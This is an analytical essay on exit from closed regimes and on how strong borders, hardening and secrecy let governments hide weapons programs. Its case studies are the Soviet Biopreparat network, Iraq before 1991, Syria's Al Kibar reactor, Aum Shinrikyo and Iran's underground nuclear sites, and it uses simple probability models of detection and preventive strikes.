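Other people are free to leave their country, but no other country will admit them. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights recognizes a right to leave any country, but international law gives nobody a general right to enter another. In May 1939, when the Nazi government was still letting Jews emigrate, the liner *St. Louis* left Germany with more than 900 passengers, nearly all of them Jewish refugees. Cuba admitted fewer than thirty and the United States none, so the ship took the rest back to Europe. More than 250 of them later died in the Holocaust.

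East Germans who wanted to leave were unusually lucky, because West Germany gave them citizenship automatically. Few other people could count on a rich neighbor that spoke their language and had to accept them. Martin's *Spillovers from Voice and Exit* compares exit to a network good, such as a telephone, which is more useful to each owner when others have one. Emigrants already settled abroad can help newcomers find work and housing, so the first people out of a closed country may have the hardest time.

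### Opening a gate that nobody can force

An impregnable regime could refuse to let anyone leave. Alexander's central government could force an island to release someone only if its forces could land there; otherwise, the island could ignore its orders. But landing would require a gap in the island's shield, which whoever runs the central government might also use for other purposes, including conquest. Nozick's framework has the same difficulty because it also needs an authority to protect people who want to leave.

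Hirschman describes a guarantee that worked. After 1880, a new law in Cuba set rules for how slave owners had to treat and pay the people they held. With help from abolitionists, many enslaved people won their freedom by bringing charges against owners who broke these rules. They succeeded because the courts had power over the owners, but nobody has that kind of power over an impregnable regime.

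One reply is to agree on guarantees before the shields are complete, while governments still have something to fear from one another. A constitution could provide some of them. *An Organizational Coase Theorem* argues that constitutional constraints on an organization increase as it becomes harder to leave, which suggests that people who expect leaving to become harder should insist on firmer limits. But a later ruler with a loyal automated army could ignore any constitution or treaty. East Germany ratified the international covenant that includes the right to leave, and still imprisoned people who tried to leave.

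A guarantee of the right to leave would be stronger if breaking it weakened the country's missile defenses. For example, free countries that supplied another country's interceptors could withhold spare parts and software updates if it stopped people from leaving. This would work only until the buyer learned to make its own. It would also give the suppliers power over the buyer's defenses, so a government that feared the suppliers might refuse the arrangement even if it didn't want to trap its people.

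Outsiders can use trade to gain some influence without breaking through a shield. In 1974 the US Congress passed the Jackson–Vanik amendment, which tied trade with communist countries to freedom of emigration. Michel and colleagues note that observers saw a correlation between American trade with the Soviet Union and the emigration of Soviet Jews. This correlation is weak evidence that the law worked. Jewish emigration fell after it passed, from about 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975, then rose to about 51,000 in 1979 before collapsing in the 1980s as US–Soviet relations worsened. Both trade and emigration may have followed the state of those relations.

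Outsiders can also pay a ruler to let individuals leave. West Germany paid ransoms for some East Germans, especially political prisoners, though probably for only about one in twenty successful emigrants. In the model, a ruler who gains 50 from a subject will release her for any ransom above 50. Ransoms give him a reason to let her go, but also to arrest more people and sell them. Neither ransoms nor trade conditions have much effect on a ruler who needs nothing from abroad.

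Governments sometimes make emigrants themselves pay. In 1972 the Soviet Union imposed a heavy tax on educated emigrants, supposedly to recover the cost of their schooling, and this helped provoke the American amendment. Sam, in *Emigration, Secession, and the Structure of International Taxation*, argues that countries should sometimes be allowed to tax their emigrants' worldwide income, because the loss of skilled people can greatly harm those who remain. A fee due before departure traps anyone who cannot raise the money, but a modest tax on later earnings does not. Such a tax could also give a ruler a reason to let productive people go, although free countries would then be collecting revenue for a tyranny.

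Free societies have the most control over how they receive people. They can offer visas, passage and citizenship without the tyrant's agreement, and each makes leaving easier or life abroad better. In the first version of the model, cutting the cost of leaving from 30 to 10 forces the ruler to raise the value of life at home from 70 to 90 if he wants to keep his subject. He may instead make leaving harder. Miller and Peters find that autocrats restrict emigration when their people would mostly go to democracies, the destinations that do the most to encourage change at home.

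Countries that take in dissidents also have to protect them, because governments pursue their critics abroad. Michel and colleagues cite a Freedom House count of 735 incidents of such repression between 2014 and 2021. In many of them, the host country's authorities helped detain or deport the dissident, as happened in Russia, Turkey and Thailand.

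## How strong defenses help conceal weapons programs

A government has a better chance of finishing a dangerous weapon in secret if it can keep out foreign spies and inspectors and stop people who know about the weapon from leaving. People who escape can reveal what they know. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a biological research institute in Leningrad, asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris. He revealed that the Soviet Union had a huge biological weapons program, in breach of a treaty it had signed in 1972.

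### Four ways to protect a program

Computer security, closed borders and air defenses that keep out reconnaissance aircraft all help a government hide a weapons program's existence or location. A government can also harden a site so that it survives an attack even if the attacker knows where it is, as Iran has tried to do by putting enrichment plants underground. A strong defense lets a government turn inspectors away, because nobody can force it to let them in. And if other countries are afraid to attack, a government has less to lose from being caught breaking a treaty.

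Concealment and hardening can conflict, because thick concrete and anti-aircraft guns attract attention. Davis and Kay, who were UN inspectors in Iraq in 1991, report in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that the country's main enrichment plant, at Tarmiya, had no air defenses and no rows of exterior fences. Iraq had instead closed the whole surrounding area to outsiders, so the plant looked unimportant.

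Defensive research can also hide a weapons program, because a laboratory that studies a disease to make a vaccine has many of the same kinds of staff and machines as one that studies it to make a weapon. A country that invests more in protection against epidemics therefore has more innocent explanations for a suspicious building. *Biological Weapons Arms Control* (Leitenberg, 1996) quotes a 1963 American intelligence estimate that the Soviet Union's defensive biological program could lead to an offensive capability and that its vaccine plants could produce weapons in quantity.

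### Attacks that nobody has prepared for

The harm an unexpected weapon can do to a well-defended world depends partly on how much warning the defenders get. Suppose a new weapon takes five years to develop and a defense against it takes two. The defenders can be ready in time if they learn of the weapon in its third year, but if they learn of it only when somebody uses it, they have no protection for two years.

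Detecting a weapons program is therefore useful even when nobody can stop it, but only if a defense against the weapon is possible. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that defensive acceleration can cope with the release of highly capable AI models, because attacking with some technologies, such as biological weapons, appears much easier than defending against them. Early warning of such a weapon would help mainly by giving outsiders a chance to stop the work.

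The secret weapon could itself be a defense. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) worry that advanced AI will produce breakthroughs that catch rival states off guard, such as a missile defense good enough to remove an enemy's ability to retaliate. A state that had one could attack its neighbors without being deterred by their nuclear weapons.

### A simple model of detection

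Suppose outsiders have the same chance, *p*, of detecting a weapons program each year, and the program needs *T* years to finish. The chance that it finishes undetected is (1 − *p*)^*T*. If outsiders can stop a program they detect with probability *q*, their overall chance of stopping it is *q* × [1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*].

If outsiders have a 20 percent chance of detecting a weapons program each year and the program takes five years, the chance that it finishes undetected is 0.8^5, or about 33 percent. Outsiders therefore detect about 67 percent of such programs. If they can stop nine in ten of those they detect, they stop about 61 percent of all such programs. If they can stop only three in ten, they stop about 20 percent.

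| Yearly chance of detection (*p*) | Chance of stopping a discovered program (*q*) | Finishes unseen | Discovered but finishes anyway | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **20%** | 90% | 33% | 7% | 61% |
| **20%** | 30% | 33% | 47% | 20% |
| **5%** | 90% | 77% | 2% | 20% |
| **5%** | 30% | 77% | 16% | 7% |

(Because of rounding, some rows do not add up to exactly 100 percent.)

A well-hardened program that outsiders often find and a well-hidden one that they could easily destroy both have about a 20 percent chance of being stopped, but the first calls for better weapons and the second for better detection. For the hardened program, the yearly chance of detection (*p*) is 20 percent and the chance that an attack destroys it (*q*) is 30 percent. Raising *p* to 50 percent raises the overall chance of stopping the program only from 20 to 29 percent, and even perfect detection could not raise it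 above 30. For the hidden program, *p* is 5 percent and *q* is 90 percent, so bombs that never failed would raise the overall chance only from 20 to 23 percent.

Delay also helps the outsiders. If export controls stretched the program from five years to ten, with *p* at 20 percent and *q* at 90 percent, the chance of stopping it would rise from 61 to 80 percent. Stopping every program is harder when many independent countries could run one. With the same *p* and *q*, the chance of stopping all of five unrelated five-year programs is about 8 percent.

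The model leaves out a good deal. A program usually becomes easier to see as it grows, and outsiders who discover it in the last month have less chance of stopping it than those who discover it in the first. Outsiders may also suspect a program for years without proof, and a program may fail even if no one outside intervenes.

### Biopreparat

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned these weapons but included no inspections. According to Leitenberg, the Soviet Union would not consider inspections on its territory until the second half of the 1980s. It built most of its illegal network after the treaty, when the United States had already renounced biological weapons, in 1969, and destroyed its stocks.

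The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons network largely behind civilian institutions. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts nearly fifty institutes and factories that worked under the cover of the Academy of Sciences, the agriculture and health ministries, and Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Ken Alibek, a Biopreparat deputy director who defected in 1992, estimated that about 70,000 scientists and technicians worked on biological weapons across all the institutions involved. From 1984, a leading aim was to make known diseases resistant to Western antibiotics, so the program was trying to defeat defenses that other countries already had.

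The treaty took effect in 1975, fourteen years before Pasechnik defected. The US government had accused the Soviet Union of violations every year since 1984, but according to the Federation of American Scientists, Pasechnik described an effort ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. A program with a 20 percent chance of detection each year would have had only about a 4 percent chance of staying hidden for fourteen years. For an even chance, the yearly risk would have had to be about 5 percent.

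Discovery did not end the program quickly. Mikhail Gorbachev denied that it existed, and it took until January 1992 for Boris Yeltsin to acknowledge what he called "a lag in implementing" the treaty. That September Russia agreed to let British and American teams visit civilian sites, but the military laboratories were still closed to them in May 1996. By then, two more defectors had reported that illegal work was continuing.

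The buildings did not need to withstand bombs, because nobody was going to bomb a country with thousands of nuclear warheads. Western governments could apply diplomatic pressure, and the US Senate backed a law that made American funding for dismantling Russian weapons conditional on Russia's commitment to arms control. Even this influence came mostly from Russia's weakness after the Soviet collapse, and a secure and prosperous Soviet Union could have ignored it.

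### Iraq before 1991

Iraq began its secret uranium enrichment effort in 1982. Over about nine years it spent perhaps $5 billion to $10 billion and employed an estimated 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. Davis and Kay thought Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb when the Gulf War interrupted the effort.

During those years the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, visited Iraq twice a year. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, explains that the agency's information came from the declared facilities at Iraq's Tuwaitha research center. These occupied little more than a quarter of the site, and the rest held work that Iraq never reported and that routine inspections did not cover. The agency could request a special inspection but had never done so, and no member state had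 given it evidence that would have justified one.

Intelligence agencies and independent experts made a different mistake by largely failing to look for the enrichment method Iraq had chosen, which the United States had abandoned after the Second World War. Davis and Kay leave open whether the quantity of ordinary equipment Iraq bought should have raised suspicions.

Allied planners noticed Tarmiya during the war but thought it might be a missile factory or a different kind of enrichment plant. An American plane diverted from another mission hit the largest building with a few rockets. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people removing equipment, which persuaded the planners that the site was important. Heavy bombers destroyed the plant, though the planners still didn't know what it did.

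Inspectors worked that out afterward, with help from an Iraqi engineer who fled in May 1991. In June they arrived unannounced at a military compound, where guards turned them away. From a water tower, some of them saw about a hundred trucks leaving by the back. Others drove around the compound and photographed the trucks, which were carrying enrichment equipment, while Iraqi security men fired at them. Under threat of further sanctions, Iraq declared its enrichment program on July 7, along with nearly 400 tonnes of previously unreported uranium.

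The inspectors had these rights because Iraq had lost a war and accepted them as a condition of the ceasefire. Iraq had concealed a huge program before the war even though its borders were vulnerable. If its borders had been impregnable, it would never have had to let the inspectors chase its trucks.

### Syria's reactor at Al Kibar

The government of Bashar al-Assad built a nuclear reactor with North Korean help in the Syrian desert near the Euphrates. American intelligence officials said the two countries had begun discussing it as early as 1997, according to the US broadcaster VOA. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor in September 2007, before it began operating. Its purpose had therefore stayed hidden from the public for up to a decade, though some governments learned of it before the attack.

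The evidence the United States published in April 2008 included photographs taken inside and around the building at several stages of construction, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties*. Interior photographs have to come from someone who has been inside, or from someone who has obtained that person's files. Assad said the building was an unfinished military site. His government cleared the ruins and never gave the IAEA satisfactory answers.

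The air strike stopped the reactor but did not reveal the rest of the program. Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government gave inspectors access to suspected sites. In July 2026 it told the IAEA about another location. Cadena 3's *Siria intentó desarrollar un reactor nuclear durante el gobierno de Bashar Assad* reports that inspectors verified about 73 tonnes of uranium metal reactor fuel there in August, nearly nineteen years after the strike. The agency also linked three other places to the reactor, including one for making fuel and one connected with plans to process used fuel. Its director general said the reactor had been nearly complete and could have produced material for nuclear weapons, according to Al-Monitor's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026).

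In Iraq, Russia and Syria, outsiders obtained much of the evidence only after a government had lost a war or fallen from power. Defenses strong enough to keep a regime in power would therefore also keep its records closed. If Assad had still been in power in 2026, the fuel would probably still be secret.

### Aum Shinrikyo

A private group without an army can sometimes rely on the law to keep inspectors out. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect led by Shoko Asahara, gained official status as a religious organization in 1989. It began trying to make biological weapons in about 1990 and later turned to chemical ones. Its biological attacks failed so completely that the authorities did not recognize them as attacks at the time.

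In June 1994 members of the sect Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the city of Matsumoto, killing several people. The police at first suspected a local man whose wife was among the victims. People living near the sect's compound also complained about fumes, and late that year investigators found chemical traces in the soil there. But the police were cautious about searching a religious organization. They were still preparing large raids when members released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway on March 20, 1995, killing at least thirteen people and injuring thousands. The raids began two days later.

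Aum had kept its work secret, or at least unproven, for about five years. The police could enter its buildings once they decided to, so *q* was high, but they acted too late. A stronger national border would have made no difference to the police. But if small groups had shields that also worked against the police, a sect like Aum could have continued even after the police knew what it was doing.

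### The argument that large programs leak

People who doubt that such programs can stay secret point out that factories need supplies from abroad, satellites can photograph construction, and thousands of employees have to keep quiet. Suppose each person who knows the secret has an independent one-in-a-million chance per year of revealing it to foreigners. If 40,000 people know (Alibek's figure for Biopreparat's workforce), the yearly chance of a leak is about 4 percent, compared with about one in 20,000 if only fifty know.

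This argument is therefore stronger for enrichment plants than for small laboratories. It is weaker where people cannot leave the country. Pasechnik could reach an embassy because his government had let him travel, and a regime with a sealed border could prevent such defections. AI could also reduce the number of potential defectors, if Hendrycks and colleagues are right that large groups of AI agents will come to rival a skilled workforce.

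Known cases may also mislead, because the record omits any program that finished or closed without being discovered. South Africa's government did not publicly admit that it had built bombs until 1993, after it had dismantled them, although other governments had long suspected it.

Technology may be improving the outsiders' chances. Lieber and Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that states are losing their ability to hide and protect nuclear arsenals. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a Belfer Center brief, the same two political scientists put the chance that a warhead from an American submarine would destroy a hardened missile silo at about 9 percent in 1985 and about 90 percent now. The chance rose because missiles became much more accurate. They think concealment is eroding more slowly than the protection that hardening provides. American forces had great trouble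 finding Iraq's mobile missiles in 1991, but they now have better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and can analyze the results much faster.

Commercial satellites have improved as well. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) compares French satellites of the late 1980s, which cost $200 million each and could distinguish details about 10 meters across, with newer ones that cost less than $5 million and can distinguish details half a meter across. One company's shoebox-sized satellites photograph the entire Earth every day. A government that builds a large plant in the desert now has to assume that many people will see it.

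Seeing a building does not reveal its purpose, however. Lieber and Press write about missiles and submarines, which are recognizable as weapons once found. Biopreparat's plants looked like ordinary factories, and allied planners misidentified Tarmiya even while choosing targets. Fetter and Sankaran also expect new technology to give states better ways to deceive their adversaries. Critics object that Lieber and Press do not compare improvements in sensors with improvements in hiding, and that sensor networks may be vulnerable to electronic attack.

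Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states deter one another from dangerous bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Barnett and Scher reply that this could be stable only if rivals can both see the projects and disrupt them. They think both conditions probably hold now, since training the most advanced systems takes many thousands of specialized chips, but a change in technology could end this. Security would also have to be strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing the systems but weak enough to let rival governments spy on and sabotage them. Better cyber defense, one of the main aims of Buterin's program, could upset that balance by making AI projects harder to detect and sabotage.

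## Underground facilities and the limits of preventive strikes

Outsiders who find a weapons program may try to end it with a preventive strike, an attack meant to stop an opponent from acquiring a weapon. A government that expects such an attack can move its most important equipment under a mountain. Rock stops bombs so well that even the most powerful air force may be unable to destroy an underground hall whose location it knows.

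### Why depth is a cheap defense

The largest conventional bomb for buried targets is the American GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator, which weighs about 30,000 pounds (13.6 tonnes). A B-2 bomber drops it from high altitude, and its weight and speed drive it into the ground before it explodes.

Since the 1960s, engineers have had equations for predicting how deep such weapons penetrate. In a widely used version, depth is proportional to *S* × *N* × (*W*/*A*)^0.7 × (*V* − 30). *W* is the bomb's weight, *A* is its cross-section, *V* is its impact speed in meters per second, and *N* depends on the shape of its nose. *S* measures how easily the ground gives way, and it can be ten times higher for clay than for rock.

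Penetration depth therefore depends as much on the ground as on the bomb. In Michigan Public's *Why America's giant bunker-busting bombs may have failed to reach their target* (2025), the journalist Geoff Brumfiel calculated that a GBU-57 could penetrate 80 meters of silty clay but only 7.9 meters of medium-strength rock. Other sources give different figures. Dhaka Courier gives at least 60 meters of earth, and The Statesman's *Geology as warfare* gives about 40 meters of moderate rock.

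These figures for rock are all far less than the depth of Iran's best-protected nuclear sites. Fordow is a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain. Pickaxe Mountain, about 2 kilometers from the enrichment plant at Natanz, contains newer tunnels whose purpose is uncertain.

| Bomb or site | Depth in meters |
|---|---|
| **GBU-57 in medium-strength rock, by Brumfiel's calculation** | 7.9 |
| **GBU-57 in moderate rock, according to The Statesman** | About 40 |
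| **Fordow** | Nearly 90 |
| **Pickaxe Mountain** | 80 to 100, and possibly more |
| **Iranian missile bases, according to a former Iranian commander** | 500 |

A bomb's penetration depth grows more slowly than its weight. Doubling the weight without changing the width increases the depth by about 62 percent, which would take Brumfiel's figure from 7.9 meters to about 13. To reach 80 meters in the same rock by weight alone, the bomb would have to be about 27 times as heavy, or some 370 tonnes, more than twice the weight of a fully loaded B-2. A faster bomb would also go deeper, but above some speed it would break up on impact.

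A defender can counter stronger earth-penetrating weapons by digging deeper. A level tunnel into a 30-degree slope gains about 58 meters of overhead rock for every 100 meters of length. Raymond Jeanloz, a geophysicist who helped write a 2005 study of earth-penetrating weapons for the US National Academies, told Brumfiel that digging deeper is cheaper and easier than building a weapon that can penetrate the extra rock.

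That study, *Effects of Nuclear Earth-Penetrator and Other Weapons*, concluded that conventional weapons could not reach many important buried targets. The shock from a nuclear explosion can crush a buried hall from a distance. Exploding the weapon a few meters underground instead of on the surface sends much more of its energy into the rock, so a weapon with 15 to 25 times less explosive power can do the same damage. But no weapon could go deep enough to contain the radioactive fallout. The committee estimated that an attack near a city could cause from thousands to more than a million casualties.

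Few governments would accept such casualties to destroy a weapon that does not exist yet. In October 2026 President Donald Trump said he would not use a nuclear weapon against Iran, according to The News International's *US may need to strike Iran's Pickaxe Mountain, says Trump*.

### What a strike can do without reaching the hall

People who work underground need air, electricity and a way in and out, all of which depend on openings or equipment at the surface. American planners targeted such openings at Fordow in June 2025. *Trump's Threat To Strike Iran's Pickaxe Mountain Bunker's "Front Door"* (Trevithick, 2026) describes how B-2s dropped a series of GBU-57s on two ventilation shafts so that each bomb would go deeper than the one before. Twelve of these bombs fell on Fordow and two on Natanz.

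Even if a strike can't reach underground equipment, it can damage it by cutting off the electricity. The centrifuges that enrich uranium spin extremely fast, and a sudden loss of power can wreck them. After Israel destroyed the electrical substation at Natanz in June 2025, Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said the blackout might have damaged the centrifuges in the underground hall.

An attacker can also collapse the entrances and bomb the shallower tunnels that lead to the main hall, if it knows where they run. The owner can dig them out again, so the attacker has to keep watching and strike the excavators whenever they appear. According to Trevithick, the United States is doing this at Isfahan, where much of Iran's enriched uranium probably lies behind collapsed tunnels. In theory it could continue indefinitely, while any equipment inside that needs regular maintenance decayed.

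Iran has also blocked some of its own tunnels. It partly sealed Fordow before the American attack and later buried entrances at other sites. This keeps out commandos and gives some extra protection against missiles, but Iran then has to dig before it can use what is inside. Soldiers trying to seize the uranium would need heavy machinery and might have to hold the site for days or weeks under fire. In September 2024 Israeli troops destroyed an underground missile factory in Syria in a single night, but Iran's nuclear sites are hundreds of miles inland, and their garrisons are probably stronger.

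### Osirak

The best-known preventive strike reached its target because the target was above ground. On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet begun operating. Iran had bombed the same site in September 1980 and done little damage.

In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer draws on Iraqi sources to argue that Iraq had no dedicated nuclear weapons program before the attack. Some of its scientists were exploring the possibility, but without a clear order or much support from the leadership. A few months after the attack, Saddam Hussein's government released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention, and he then led a secret effort to enrich uranium. An often-repeated estimate is that the nuclear staff grew from about 400 before the attack to about 7,000.

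Osirak would also have been difficult to use for making a bomb, because it was poorly suited to producing plutonium in quantity, French technicians would have worked there for years, and the IAEA would have inspected it. The Israeli attack led Iraq to replace it with the enrichment project, which inspectors failed to notice until 1991.

Some historians think Saddam would have sought a bomb anyway. Hal Brands and David Palkki, in *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (2011), use captured Iraqi records to show that he was already talking in the late 1970s about how a nuclear weapon would help the Arabs fight a long war against Israel. If he was going to start a weapons program whatever Israel did, the attack may have affected when it began and how secret it was more than whether it happened.

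The attack also forced Iraq to take a slower route to the bomb. Braut-Hegghammer accepts this and calls the overall effect mixed. Uranium enrichment was technically harder than producing plutonium in a reactor, and Iraq managed the project badly. Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990 and brought on the war that ended the program. Dick Cheney, the US defense secretary during that war, later thanked the 1981 commander of Israel's air force for making the American task easier.

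That defense of the raid relies on Saddam invading Kuwait when he did, which nobody in 1981 could have predicted. If he had waited a few more years, he might have had a nuclear weapon. The raid gained about a decade in which something else could go wrong for Iraq, but it also left outsiders unaware of how close Iraq was getting to a bomb.

### The wider record

Attacks on nuclear programs are rare, and the main campaigns have involved the programs of only four countries.

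| Target | Attackers | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| **German heavy-water supplies in Norway, 1943–44** | Norwegian, British and American forces | Germany lost the war without coming close to a bomb |
| **Osirak, Iraq, 1980–81** | Iran, then Israel | Iraq began secret uranium enrichment |
| **Bushehr, Iran, 1984–88** | Iraq | Iran completed a power reactor there with Russian help more than twenty years later |
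| **Iraqi enrichment sites, 1991** | The United States and its allies | Inspectors found and dismantled what the bombing had missed |
| **Al Kibar, Syria, 2007** | Israel | Syria did not rebuild the reactor but hid related sites until after Assad fell |
| **Iranian enrichment sites, 2025–26** | Israel and the United States | Iran kept inspectors out of the damaged sites |

The political scientist Dan Reiter argues in *Preventive Attacks against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005) that the Israeli raid did not substantially delay Iraq's progress toward a bomb. In a wider review published in 2006, which also covered attacks on chemical and biological programs, he concluded that limited strikes have generally achieved little.

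Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann reached a somewhat more favorable conclusion in *Attacking the Atom* (2011). They found that attacks can delay a nuclear program by destroying facilities that are hard to replace and by making foreign suppliers more cautious. But they thought future attackers would have trouble repeating the most successful strikes.

The record is hard to interpret because governments do not choose their targets at random. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) found that between 1941 and 2000, states were more likely to attack, or consider attacking, highly autocratic countries and countries they had fought before. Such governments may be unusually determined to get a bomb. If a program continues after an attack, it may be more because the government is determined than because the bombs had little effect.

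Weapons programs ended most clearly when the target's government lost a war and could no longer keep outsiders away, as in Germany in 1945 and Iraq in 1991. Al Kibar is the best case of an air strike working on its own. Syria had only one reactor and could not easily replace it without foreign help. A country that can make its own centrifuges can replace a lost plant much more easily and build the new one under a mountain.

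### Iran and the strikes of June 2025

By 2025 Iran had two main enrichment plants, at Natanz and Fordow. On June 12 the IAEA's governing board found that Iran had broken its obligations by failing since 2019 to explain nuclear material and activities at undeclared locations. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on June 13, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

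Israel's targets included the two enrichment plants, the nuclear complex at Isfahan, an unfinished reactor at Arak, and dozens of laboratories, factories and other sites (Al-Batati, 2026, *Is Iran's Pickaxe Mountain beyond the reach of US bunker-busters?*). The United States joined on June 22 with attacks on Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, and Israel's campaign lasted until June 24.

American officials soon disagreed about what the strikes had achieved. A classified early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency found only limited damage to the centrifuges at Fordow and estimated a delay of a few months at most, according to an official who spoke to Brumfiel. The White House insisted that the bombs had completely destroyed their targets. In July a Pentagon spokesman estimated a delay of one to two years.

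Outside experts had to rely largely on satellite photographs. ThePrint's *Post-US strike satellite images show 'severe damage' to Fordow, but experts disagree* describes six holes where bombs had apparently entered the mountain. Some experts thought the bombs had severely damaged or even destroyed the plant, but the photographs could not show the underground hall.

The estimates also differ because "delay" can mean several things. Iran might need years to rebuild a large enrichment industry but much less time to make one bomb. Before the strikes, the IAEA calculated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Weapons generally use uranium enriched to about 90 percent, but most of the work is in the early stages, so uranium at 60 percent has already had about 98 percent of the work needed.

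In principle, about 170 of Iran's advanced centrifuges could finish enriching enough uranium for one bomb in about seven weeks, and they would fit in an ordinary industrial building. Iran would still have to turn the uranium into metal and make a working weapon. But a strike that destroys thousands of centrifuges may do little to stop Iran from making a bomb if a few hundred others and the uranium survive at secret sites.

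### Pickaxe Mountain and the war of 2026

The June 2025 strikes did not target Pickaxe Mountain. Iran had begun a new tunnel complex there in 2020, after an explosion, which it called sabotage, wrecked a centrifuge workshop at Natanz. According to 24 Chasa's *Тръмп се закани да удари ядрен обект, заровен дълбоко под планина*, the head of Iran's nuclear program said at the time that the country was building a larger and more modern hall "in the heart of the mountain" to make advanced centrifuges. An older set of tunnels under the same mountain dates from about 2007. IAEA inspectors have never been inside the mountain.

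Work sped up after the strikes. CSIS, a Washington research institute, compared satellite images from June and September 2025 and found that Iran had built a security wall around the whole site. Iran had also lengthened some tunnel entrances and was covering them with gravel and sand.

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began a much larger war against Iran. They hit nuclear facilities again and, according to Fox News, had struck more than 7,800 targets by the war's eighteenth day. Pickaxe Mountain was still untouched when the two sides signed an interim ceasefire agreement in June. Fighting resumed on July 7 (Sutherland and Cleary 2026, *What Is Pickaxe Mountain, Iran's Underground Nuclear Site That Trump Is Threatening?*), and Trump said several times that month that he would soon attack the mountain.

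He had apparently not done so by early November. NDTV Profit's *'Can Do That In 10 Mins'* (2026) quotes him as saying that "one or two sites" remained and naming Pickaxe Mountain as a possible target. He said he was in no hurry and that talks with Iran were continuing.

The two air forces may have spared the site under the mountain because it contained nothing valuable enough to attack. David Albright, a former weapons inspector who runs the Institute for Science and International Security, said in July that he had heard this was the reason. His institute judged in June that the site was not yet operating. The mountain's depth may have mattered too, since there was little reason to use scarce bombs on an empty hall they might not reach.

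Nobody outside Iran can be sure that Pickaxe Mountain is empty, although an inspector could have checked in a day. *Why Iran's Pickaxe Mountain is a tough target for the US* (Babayani, 2026) cites a report that Israeli intelligence believed Iran might have moved thousands of centrifuges or centrifuge parts there after June 2025. Israel also suspects that the mountain holds part of the uranium stockpile, according to *What is Pickaxe Mountain, Iran's secretive facility* (Yeung, 2026). Trump said that the centrifuges might be there but that the United States had no record of it. He and an Iranian official each said in July that there was no nuclear activity at the site, according to *'Deeper, larger and more fortified'* (Ynet, 2026).

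In September, Bermudez (2026), in *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, found more construction at Pickaxe Mountain in 2026 than at any earlier time. *Verification gaps and hardened sites complicate US response to Iran's nuclear moves* (Gulf News, 2026) reports that workers seem to have moved from excavating the tunnels to fitting out the inside. The US Air Force is developing a successor to the GBU-57, but it will not be ready for some time.

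In December 2025, about six months after the first strikes, Iran also began clearing land at Behjatabad, a mountain site between Isfahan and Pickaxe Mountain. UA.News' *Iran rapidly building new underground facility* (2026) reports that the work there is unusually fast and that the fenced area may eventually cover about 12,000 acres. Albright's institute does not know what the site is for. It could be for missiles, but analysts now have to monitor it too.

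### What inspectors knew in November 2026

The IAEA stopped its checks when the bombing began in June 2025 and withdrew all its inspectors by the end of that month for their safety. Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), which reproduces the agency's report of November 13, 2026 in Persian, includes a chronology of the failed efforts to resume the checks. On July 2, 2025, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo that September on procedures for new inspections, but Iran canceled the agreement on November 20.

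A year later, Iran still had not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites. In September 2026 they visited the nuclear power plant at Bushehr, the only facility about which Iran had given the IAEA information. The agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council the same month, the first such referral in twenty years, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026).

The agency's estimate of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium was seventeen months old. Grossi said in June 2026 that the widespread impression was that the stockpile remained near Isfahan, where it had been before the strikes. Nobody had counted it, and the agency told member states that it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared nuclear material in peaceful use. The agency said this because it lacked evidence, which does not mean it had found uranium going into a weapon.

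Inspectors knew even less about the plant they had hoped to visit on June 13, 2025. Diplomats thought it was in the tunnels at Isfahan, but the agency did not know exactly where it was, whether it contained nuclear material, or whether Iran had finished it. CNA reports that the agency was "increasingly concerned" that it had not been able to inspect the plant.

Iran blames the threats against it for the impasse over inspections. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (2026) reports that Iran refused to resume discussions about them while Trump was publicly threatening to bomb its nuclear facilities. The threats may be an excuse, but a government that expects an attack has a reason to keep inspectors out, because their reports reveal where its equipment is and whether earlier bombs destroyed it.

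### Whether delay is worth the loss of knowledge

A strike can delay the building of a bomb but also make the work harder to detect. Whether the delay is worth the loss of visibility depends on what would have happened without the strike.

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a government will try to build a bomb in the next five years, that inspectors would miss one attempt in ten, and that outsiders can stop any attempt they detect. The chance that the government gets a bomb is then 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 percent. Now suppose a strike makes the government more determined and more secretive, so that the chance it tries rises to 40 percent and outsiders would miss half of all attempts. If the strike caused no delay, the chance of a bomb would rise to 20 percent. The strike leaves the attackers better off only if it causes so much delay that fewer than one in ten of the undetected attempts could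 finish within the five years.

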